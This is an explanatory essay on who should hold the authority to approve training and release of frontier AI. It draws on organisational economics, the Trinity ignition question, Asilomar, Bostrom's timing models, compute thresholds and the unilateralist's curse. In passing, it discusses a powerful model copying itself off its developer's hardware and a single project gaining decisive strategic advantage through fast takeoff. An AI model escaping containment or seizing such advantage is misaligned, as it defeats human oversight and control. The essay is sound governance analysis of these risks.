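# Who should decide whether potentially dangerous AI is built and released

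## What a decision right is, and which decisions about AI are at stake

AI governance is the study of the rules and institutions through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns which tests a system should pass and which safeguards it needs. Another part concerns who has the authority to approve or forbid building or releasing a system that could hurt people who had no part in making it. This question is most pressing for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Private companies build most of them. Much of the worry is about what may follow: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would greatly exceed them in nearly every field.

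In their paper on the economics of organisations, *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. Someone holds such a right if the state will, where necessary, use its police powers to enforce the decision. They use "right" without moral meaning, so a company can hold a decision right that it ought not to hold.

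Who holds a decision right matters because the holder will usually put its own interests first. In *Externalities and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, Bester (2004) models authority as the right to make decisions that affect others when no contract can fix the decision beforehand. An employer who collects a project's output but does not bear the worker's effort tends to prefer projects that are too large, while the worker tends to prefer projects that are too small. The right should go to whichever party's bias does less damage. Bester's model covers the members of one firm. It does not count the losses of outsiders who have no contract with the firm, such as people put at risk by a dangerous AI system.

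### Proposing, approving, carrying out, checking

Important decisions tend to involve several people. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide the decision process into four steps. Initiation is making proposals, ratification is choosing which ones go ahead, implementation is carrying those out, and monitoring is measuring people's performance and rewarding them accordingly. Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management" because the same people usually do both, and they call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

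Managers of organisations such as large corporations and nonprofits do not bear much of the financial result of their own decisions. A manager who spends other people's money has some reason to favour projects that benefit himself. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that such organisations survive because no one person has exclusive management and control of the same decision. A board at the top can hire, fire and pay the senior managers, and it ratifies and monitors the major decisions. Auditors apply the same thinking when they advise that the clerk who sends out bills should not also record the payments.

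Fama and Jensen do not expect separation everywhere, because it is costly. Where one or two people in a small firm have all the relevant knowledge, it is more efficient to let them decide alone and make them the only owners, so that they bear the losses. That alternative is not available for dangerous AI, because nobody can make the losses from an engineered pandemic fall only on the people who approved the model that helped to cause it. The argument for separate approval and monitoring therefore seems to apply to AI, but it has a gap. The people who bear the risk in Fama and Jensen's account are mostly investors and customers, who chose to contract with the firm. A board that answers to shareholders may monitor managers faithfully and still approve a risk to people who have no such contract.

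A separate approver is also worth little if she knows only what the proposer tells her. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a principal (a board, say) can overrule the projects that an agent (the management) suggests. Both spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth; the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. A principal who knows the facts picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite, worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She approves it, because she might do worse by choosing blind. Her expected payoff is

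E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort to learn. The middle term is rubber-stamping. Suppose that a board gets to the bottom of one proposal in five (E = 0.2) and the management nine in ten (e = 0.9). The management's recommendation then settles the matter 72% of the time and the board's own judgement 20%, although the board never gives up its right to refuse.

In this model, overload and urgency both shift real authority from the principal to the agent. More scrutiny has a drawback, since an agent who expects the principal to overrule him investigates less and, if their interests diverge enough, may also tell her less. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite project is worth something to the principal, which is why an uninformed board does better to approve than to refuse. That assumption is in doubt for a potentially catastrophic AI system, so an approver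 who does not understand the proposal has good reason to refuse by default.

### Where someone can say yes or no

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer first trains it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. This stage takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months, and engineers save copies of the weights along the way. They then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks with a reward for good answers, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant or an agent that can operate software. Testers probe the model, staff begin to use it, and customers may get access over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers. The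 finished model is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run and alter it.

Launch day is thus only one of several decision points.

| Decision | Initiation: someone proposes | Ratification: the approver judges | Implementation | Monitoring | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | A size, a budget, a data set | Whether to seek this much capability | Engineers launch the run | Chip use, security | Yes, at the cost of the money spent |
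| Continue the run | Going past a checkpoint | Test results so far | Engineers resume training | New abilities | Yes, by stopping and deleting |
| Internal deployment | Use by staff | Containment and access rules | Staff put the model to work | Logs of its activity | Access yes, theft of the weights no |
| Limited access | A list of outside users | Who may use it, and for what | Company opens accounts | Users' reports, misuse | Largely |
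| Public release | A launch | Safeguards against misuse at scale | Company opens the service | Incidents | The service yes, harm done no |
| Publishing the weights | A download | The worst use by anyone, for good | Company posts the files | Very little to observe | No |
| Building the successor | Research tasks for the model | How much work people can still check | Model writes code, runs experiments | Share of unchecked work | In part |
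| Withdrawal | A shutdown | Harm of keeping it against harm of losing it | Company cuts access | Whether copies remain elsewhere | Yes, the service can resume |

The early rows matter because a model can be dangerous before it is released. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a scenario in which the US government runs a single AGI project, without taking a position on whether it should. She points out that thieves could steal the weights of a model in internal use, that its developers could misuse it, and that a powerful enough system might copy itself off the company's hardware before training has ended. Abilities can also appear without warning, so whoever approves a training run can't yet know what the model will be able to do. It would be odd for that approval to cover every later decision.

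Hastings-Woodhouse's design has checkpoints where the project must make an affirmative case for safety before it continues. A board would have binding authority over key decisions, particularly training new models and widening a system's permissions, and the team that monitors risk would be separate from the people who manage it. This is close to what Fama and Jensen would prescribe. The information problem remains because the technical staff will learn of a danger first, so she devotes much of her attention to reporting rules, a channel for dissent and whistleblower protection.

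A decision about AI can be reversible in some respects and not in others. A company can close a public service quickly, but it cannot undo a crime that someone committed with the model's help. Publishing a model's weights is clearly irreversible, because downloaded copies persist even if the company stops offering the model. Building a successor is a less clear case, since the company can stop but the code, the results and perhaps the next model remain. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, note that irreversibility makes matters worse when any one of several actors can go ahead alone, and that even a reversible action may do its harm before people notice.

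### Who might hold these rights

The candidates include the developer's managers and engineers, its board, a national government, and a group of states acting by treaty. They also include a world body, such as the one the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the affected public, whether it votes or acts through representatives.

Real authority is the practical ability to decide, which now depends on who has the weights, the chips, the passwords and the understanding. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and who holds it differs by country and by decision. Neither settles who ought to decide, which is a moral and practical question. A developer with enough chips of its own can start a training run or post a model's weights without anyone's help. A government may have the legal power to forbid a release but not know that the model exists. People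 in other countries would share the harm but may have neither that legal power nor any knowledge of the model.

Jensen and Meckling help explain the mismatch. Decisions go better when the person who holds the right also has the relevant knowledge, which can be achieved by moving either the knowledge or the right. Technical knowledge is hard to transfer because the recipient has to understand it well enough to act on it. That favours leaving decisions with developers, but it leaves what Jensen and Meckling call the control problem, which is how to get a self-interested decision-maker to use the right for the common objective. Companies try to solve that problem themselves through safety frameworks, the published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Proposals to give the decisions to governments or the public face the difficulty of transferring the knowledge instead.

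### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, faced a question of this kind about the whole planet. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If the bomb's heat started that reaction, and the reaction produced enough heat to sustain itself, it might burn through the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces this fear to the physicist Edward Teller, who raised it at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942.

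Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, recalled what happened next in an interview with the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller had Emil Konopinski do a fuller calculation. The main result, given in a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, was that heated air at any temperature loses more energy through radiation than the reactions supply. Where the physics was uncertain, Konopinski and his two co-authors assumed the more dangerous value. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments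 for global catastrophes*, finds the analysis convincing, but notes that the three still mentioned a distant chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way and asked for further work.

According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer continued the project while they tried to quantify the risk, because they feared a German bomb and felt they had to press ahead.

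Sources disagree about what risk Compton would have accepted. The writer Pearl Buck published an interview with him in 1959. By Kent's account of it, Compton would have called off the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of that. Kent multiplies such numbers by the number of lives at stake. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the larger figure means about 7,000 expected deaths and the smaller one fewer than 800.

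Probably nobody calculated either figure. Kent found nothing in the Los Alamos analysis that would yield a probability. Bethe gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and in 2000, replying to Kent through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made the number up. Compton seems never to have corrected the article, so Kent infers that he did state the number.

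Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. If so, Compton's approval was a rubber stamp in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and a few theorists held the real authority. Even his formal authority over the test is unclear, because General Leslie Groves commanded the project. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes the pressure to test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, which did not encourage anyone to reconsider. Hours before the explosion, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on the end of the world. This annoyed Groves at first, but he later thought it had been good for everyone's nerves.

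The theorists got the physics right, but they were also working on the bomb, and neither Kent nor Horgan mentions an elected official who heard of the question before the test. Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, but only after the war.

Kent mainly criticises the handling of a later case, the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The laboratory asked a group of outside physicists to review whether the machine could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They first said that an upper bound on the risk of roughly one in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. After Kent objected, they withdrew that language and relied on theoretical arguments, which physicists generally find convincing. Kent believes the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version,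 and he knows of no attempt to obtain approval again using the revised one. He wants acceptable risk limits to be agreed in advance, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

### Asilomar

Molecular biologists responded more openly to a worry about their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance or those from tumour viruses, might escape from a laboratory. Berg's group had no power to forbid the experiments and relied on the signatories' standing. Few laboratories could yet do the work, and researchers largely complied.

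About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to settle what should replace the pause. The organisers invited mainly molecular biologists from the United States and abroad, along with a few lawyers, and let journalists attend. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated hazard, with more secure laboratories for the riskier experiments and host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to defer a few kinds of experiment, such as those with genes from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines, giving formal authority to rules that the researchers had largely worked out themselves.

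Environmental groups, laboratory support staff and people who lived near the laboratories had no real part in the agreement, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Neighbours later got a say in one city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a new containment laboratory in 1976. The city council held public hearings, secured a temporary halt to the riskier work and set up a review board of local residents, most of whom had no training in the field. After some months of study, the board recommended that the research go ahead with safeguards somewhat stricter than the federal ones.

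## Paths to advanced AI, and how the path settles who can decide

The pause in gene-splicing held partly because few laboratories could do the work. If people could have done it at home with a manual, nobody could have gathered everyone relevant at Asilomar. The requirements for building a technology largely determine how many people can build it, and so how many are in a position to refuse. For advanced AI, those requirements depend on which path people take to develop it.

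*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes five routes to superintelligence. The most direct is machine AI, software that engineers write or train to think. In whole brain emulation, technicians would scan a particular human brain in fine detail and run a computer model of its neurons, without needing to understand how thought arises from them. Biological enhancement would raise human intelligence, for instance by genetic selection of embryos. Brain-computer interfaces would link people to machines through implants. Networks and organisations could also make humanity cleverer as a group, much as the internet already has.

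These routes would give the decision to very different people. Embryo selection would leave it with parents, clinics and legislatures, and its effects would take a generation to appear. Emulation would need scanning facilities, image-processing software and years of detailed modelling, so only large projects could attempt it, and outsiders would have advance warning. In 2014, Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away. He thought an unexpected conceptual breakthrough in AI was always possible, and that it could come from almost anyone.

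Bostrom nevertheless expected machine AI to become the most powerful form. A review of his book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), highlights his reasons: engineers can copy software, edit it, and give it more memory and processing power. Bostrom thought implants were unpromising because brain surgery is dangerous and the eyes already deliver more information than the brain can use. He expected biological enhancement to matter mostly because it would produce cleverer people to work on AI.

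### Changing the order of arrival

Scientists often oppose cuts to funding for dangerous research by arguing that someone else will do the work anyway. Bostrom observes that they almost never use this argument against an increase in funding, although it applies there just as well. National interest may explain the double standard. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to the whole world. If rivals will build it regardless, the harm will happen either way, so even a fairly altruistic government may decide to build it for the benefit.

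He accepts much of the premise. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture leaves open when they acquire it, who does so, and in what circumstances. He therefore proposes a principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin), and speed up those that reduce it. Brundage finds the principle hard to disagree with, but complains that the book offers little guidance on which technologies to favour or how. The principle also presupposes someone who can apply it, but many governments and companies pay for research, and none of them controls the relative speed of whole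 fields.

The order in which technologies arrive matters because some protect against others. A well-made superintelligence could reduce the danger from advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers in turn. Bostrom therefore sees a possible case for hastening superintelligence, even if it is the riskiest technology. But this case assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. He gives good reasons to think it would be less dangerous if it arrived several decades later, mainly because researchers would have longer to work on the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligent system does.

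He also distinguishes two ways risk can depend on time. A state risk accumulates as long as the world stays in some condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while armed rivals face each other. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as crossing a minefield, and going faster does not necessarily reduce it. In 2014 he judged the existing state risks low enough that a decade's delay would add little risk, while an extra decade of preparation might help a lot.

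If human enhancement made people cleverer, they would build AI sooner and have fewer years to prepare. Bostrom still tentatively favours enhancement because he thinks the control problem calls for foresight and theory, where talent can make up for lost time. His argument looks weaker now because much safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and those experiments take time and access to the models. His own later work on timing also gives a large role to experiments on the finished system.

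Someone who accepts all the reasons for delay may still argue for speed. Bostrom finds an example in the writings of Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology. The argument is that the risks are great and reducing them takes long preparation, but society will prepare only once it takes the prospect seriously, which will happen only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early has weaker tools and takes longer to succeed, so starting immediately gives society the most time to prepare. In a harsher version, small catastrophes are welcome because they frighten people into taking precautions.

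Bostrom calls these second-guessing arguments. People who make them treat everyone else as irrational, and hope to get a better response by exploiting people's biases than by telling them the truth. He thinks the near-term effects of this might sometimes be predictable enough to act on, but he sees a moral case against it because it makes it harder for anyone to find out what others really believe. A further objection is that a developer who builds a dangerous system to alarm the public has already made the decision that the alarm was supposed to let the public make.

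### The detour through brain emulation

People who despair of controlling AI may prefer to reach machine intelligence by copying human brains. Bostrom questions three supposed advantages of this approach. We know what human minds can do, but not how one would respond to being enhanced. An emulation might inherit the motives of the person copied, but only if the copy is very accurate, and people can be selfish and cruel. The transition to machine intelligence might be slower, though he is unsure why it should be.

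The larger difficulty is that AI would still follow. It is the more powerful technology in its mature form, so a world that builds emulations first faces two dangerous transitions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that the emulation step carries a 10% risk. Let x be the risk of the later AI step, given that the world has survived the first one. The detour is safer if

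1 − 0.9 × (1 − x) < 0.3

which requires x to be below about 22%. Emulations would have to remove more than a quarter of the danger of AI just to pay for their own.

Bostrom imagines a project with a six-month lead whose brain emulations run 100,000 times faster than a human brain. The emulations could spend the equivalent of fifty thousand years thinking about safe AI before a rival's emulations appeared. This depends on the emulations being cooperative, patient and careful, so whoever chose which brain to scan would be making a very important decision.

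A second problem is what Bostrom calls technology coupling, where developing one technology is very likely to lead to another. Research towards emulation would reveal a lot about how brains work. That might be enough to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without reproducing any person. Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI to be more dangerous, on average, than AI that engineers design from scratch, because its builders could copy components they did not understand and it would not have human motives by default.

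Coupling changes the example calculation considerably. Suppose an emulation programme has an even chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, with a 40% risk of catastrophe. For the programme's overall risk to be below 30%, the branch that reaches emulation must carry a total risk below 20%, which requires x to be below about 11%. Bostrom concludes that pursuing emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI developed directly, and who worry little about neuromorphic AI or the second transition.

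### The case for speed

Bostrom reaches these conclusions from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which counts possible future people equally with those alive today. The person-affecting perspective counts only people who already exist or who will exist whatever anyone decides. It gives much more reason to hurry, because almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that served human ends might be able to stop ageing.

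About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76% of a world population of just over eight billion. If success would give every survivor a very long life, then on a simple break-even calculation a year's delay helps people alive today only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe enough to offset the deaths during that year. If the risk starts at 20%, it has to fall by about 0.6 of a percentage point.

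That is a low threshold for a year of safety research to meet, but the calculation depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing quickly and for everyone, and that nothing else would do so first. It also assumes that no outcome is worse than death, and that extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths, which gives no weight to the loss of all later generations.

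Bostrom (2026) develops the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If a successful launch ended ageing and gave everyone the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and launching kills everyone with probability x, then launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

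The more realistic choice is how long to wait. In his basic model the risk starts at p₀ and declines continuously at rate r as safety research proceeds. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. The delay that maximises expected remaining life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Suppose that the initial risk is 20% and that each year of research removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. With Bostrom's mortality rate of 2.5% a year, the best delay is then about eight months.

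He gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 remaining years, but current mortality is 0.76%, less than a third of that. Using the current rate in the same formula raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. But the constant 2.5% rate clearly overstates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting, and the choice of rate affects the best delay more than the paper's tables might suggest.

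Bostrom then adds discounting of the future, risk aversion, and differences in quality of life. He also divides development into phases. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

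A plan to hurry first and pause later needs somebody with the power to pause. A leading developer could pause until a competitor catches up, which Bostrom finds relatively attractive because such a pause ends by itself. He admits that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might also push the work into the military or outlive its purpose. An international ban could address these problems, but it would require a powerful enforcement system and be more likely to become permanent. Bostrom declines to recommend a policy. Still, anyone who follows this plan is relying on the restraint of whichever developer reaches advanced AI first.

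The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait than people who are young and comfortable. So even if everyone agreed on the risks, an expert could not work out one date that is best for everyone. Bostrom notes that a body whose members were always fairly young and healthy might postpone the launch forever.

In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark (2026) summarised the paper as a case for going ahead, with a possible slowdown at the very end. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down.

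Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where many of the replies reject its premises. Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things people want, such as happy children, a world that carries on, or one they can understand. In his version of the surgical analogy, a planner decides when to operate and nobody consults the patient. Bostrom answered that he regards the person-affecting view as one part of a complicated ethics that is worth studying separately, not as the whole truth.

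Another critic said that the choice of ethical view settles the result in advance. If only the lifespans of existing people count, and only AI can extend them, then a huge gamble is almost automatically justified. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. The critic made a good point in response, that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. The 97% threshold depends on not caring whether any exist. Bostrom added a note to the online text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* saying that he had left the analysis of existential risk for future work, and that anyone seeking the best date all things considered would need to weigh other factors too.

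Some replies dispute the list of outcomes rather than the ethics. If powerful people make AI obey only them, the rest of humanity might end up in permanent servitude, which for many would be worse than death. The risk that matters then depends partly on who controls the launch. Other participants asked why longevity medicine gets so little space. Bostrom agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far.

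### One project or many

The path to advanced AI affects how many parties can decide largely through the speed of the last stage. Bostrom calls this stage, from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, the takeoff. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. He treats the rate of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the system does most of this work itself, each gain in ability increases the effort, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty grows as fast.

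If takeoff lasts a week, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival finishes before the rival begins. Brundage describes Bostrom's conclusion that one project could get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. A lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others is called a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival is never far behind, and governments have time to learn what is happening and step in.

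If takeoff is fast, a handful of programmers might decide humanity's future. Bostrom calls this "a hideous responsibility for any mortal to shoulder", and adds that they could not escape it by abandoning the project, because doing so would also affect the whole world. An outside approver could do little without having gained the authority, and the knowledge to use it, before takeoff started. If takeoff is slow, many parties would make decisions, and the danger would come from one of them acting alone and from competition between them.

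Brundage reports several doubts about the fast case. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, which people improve in many places, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, thought rising complexity might stop machines from improving further, as it may have stopped brains.

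So far the industry looks more like Hanson's picture. Bostrom himself puts the gap between leading developers at a few months in 2026. But this gap is weak evidence about a later stage, because Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff is about what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

### Computing power as a point of control

Bostrom thinks faster computers are probably bad from the impersonal perspective. They bring superintelligence closer, which leaves less time to prepare. They also let less skilled people build it, and encourage brute-force methods that produce systems nobody fully understands. If the right program arrives after hardware has become much better than it needs to be, the spare capacity could make takeoff more abrupt. Abundant hardware also helps small projects compete with large ones, which he thinks may be more likely to solve the control problem.

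However, a fast takeoff makes it more likely that one actor ends up in charge, which could prevent later conflict, and an early superintelligence might remove other dangers. Bostrom tentatively opposed faster hardware, but he doubted that anyone could do much about it and advised people to direct their efforts elsewhere.

Things turned out differently because developers found that they could make neural networks more capable by making them larger and training them on more data. This takes enormous amounts of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold each year. It estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Only a few companies and governments can afford training runs of that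 size.

The path people took therefore requires heavy equipment, as emulation would, and outsiders can see some of it being assembled. Bostrom thought this would not be true of AI. The path also has the drawback he feared in neuromorphic AI, since developers can train a network successfully without understanding how it works.

Governments can regulate advanced AI through the computing power it requires, because chips are physical objects, only a few firms make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre needs land and a great deal of electricity. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Officials can use these thresholds to decide which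 developers to question, but the thresholds don't measure what a model can do, so regulators still have to rely on the developer's account of that.

Better methods steadily weaken this control. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴, well under the European threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training does not cover.

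Leading developers also benefit from the better methods, and apply them to their larger stock of chips. A few developers can therefore remain the only ones with the most capable models while last year's abilities spread to many more people. Those abilities spread faster when a developer publishes its model's weights. How many people get to decide depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If only the most capable model of its day is dangerous, control of compute can keep the number of people who decide small as long as training stays expensive. If models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the number of people who can build one grows each year.

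## The unilateralist's curse: when any one developer can go ahead alone

The more people who can build a dangerous technology, the more likely that one of them will misjudge it, even if all of them mean well. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other settlers could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

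Bostrom and colleagues use Austin's rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, harmful actions happen too often because the most optimistic actor decides. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders' estimates of an oil field's value are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and tends to pay too much.

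Nuclear physicists faced the problem in 1939. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting a uranium atom releases more neutrons than it takes to split it, so a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments. At first he decided to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others kept quiet for the same reason. But the secret was safe only if they all kept quiet. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to hold back its measurements, but it published them that spring. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Ministry about nuclear explosives.

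When war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues give him too much credit when they say he set off the British bomb project. A 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to start it. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

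### The model

Suppose N actors could each carry out a project. All of them want the common good, and the project is worth V to the world no matter who carries it out. Nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error, independent of the other actors' errors, and she proceeds if her estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V is negative, an actor holds back with probability F(−V), because her error is then too small to lift the estimate above zero. All N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that at least one wrongly proceeds is

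P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor wrongly proceeds 16% of the time. The probability that at least one actor proceeds is 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty.

In the model, the problem comes entirely from letting the highest estimate decide. No one is selfish, and errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, describes the opposite effect. If voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. This is because the errors tend to cancel out when estimates are combined, whereas the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value in a larger group.

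### Majorities and vetoes

The opposite problem arises when a project needs everyone's agreement. The most pessimistic actor then decides, and good projects fail. Bostrom and colleagues cite a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses.

The table compares rules for five actors with the same errors as before. The percentages are calculated from the model's assumptions and do not come from the paper, which charts the average payoffs of several rules.

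| Rule | Bad project (V = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V = +1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may proceed | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two must approve | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three must approve (a majority) | 3% | 3% |
| Four must approve | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 58% |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 16% | 16% |

A majority vote is the best of these if the two mistakes are equally bad, which they rarely are. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in organisations that screen proposals. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends their analysis to panels of AI models and proves that the rule should be stricter when false approvals are more harmful.

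Suppose each of the five actors votes correctly 84% of the time, and good and bad projects are equally common. A majority is the best rule as long as approving a bad project is less than about five times as bad as refusing a good one. Above that ratio the group should require four votes, and above about 150 it should require all five. Above about 4,200 it should refuse however the actors vote, because even five approvals leave too much chance of error. Anyone who thinks the bad outcome is extinction may well put the ratio higher than that, and would then need more voters or more accurate ones before accepting any vote in favour.

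### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for situations where any one actor can carry out or spoil a project. Under this principle, actors who want to serve the common good should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that the group would undertake the right number of projects on average if everyone did the same. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

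The obvious remedy is for the actors to talk. If they pool their data and reasoning, they may come to agree, and if they don't, they can at least act on a joint estimate. But talking takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. A scientist who has worked out how to make a virus spread through the air can't ask everyone whether to publish the method without revealing it. The actors may also still disagree after full discussion, as has happened among AI researchers who have read the same arguments for years.

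An actor who can't consult anyone can still set a stricter threshold for proceeding. Her decision matters only if nobody else proceeds, so she should ask what the project is worth given that everyone else has judged it harmful. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which projects are worth zero on average and their values vary as widely as the actors' errors in estimating them. A lone actor should proceed if her estimate is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four.

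With four actors and a threshold of 1, a project worth −1 goes ahead about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they trust their estimates. But they also miss a project worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens if they trust their estimates. (These percentages are again calculated from the model.) To find the right threshold, each actor must know how many others there are and how unreliable everyone's judgement is, and must trust the others to use the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

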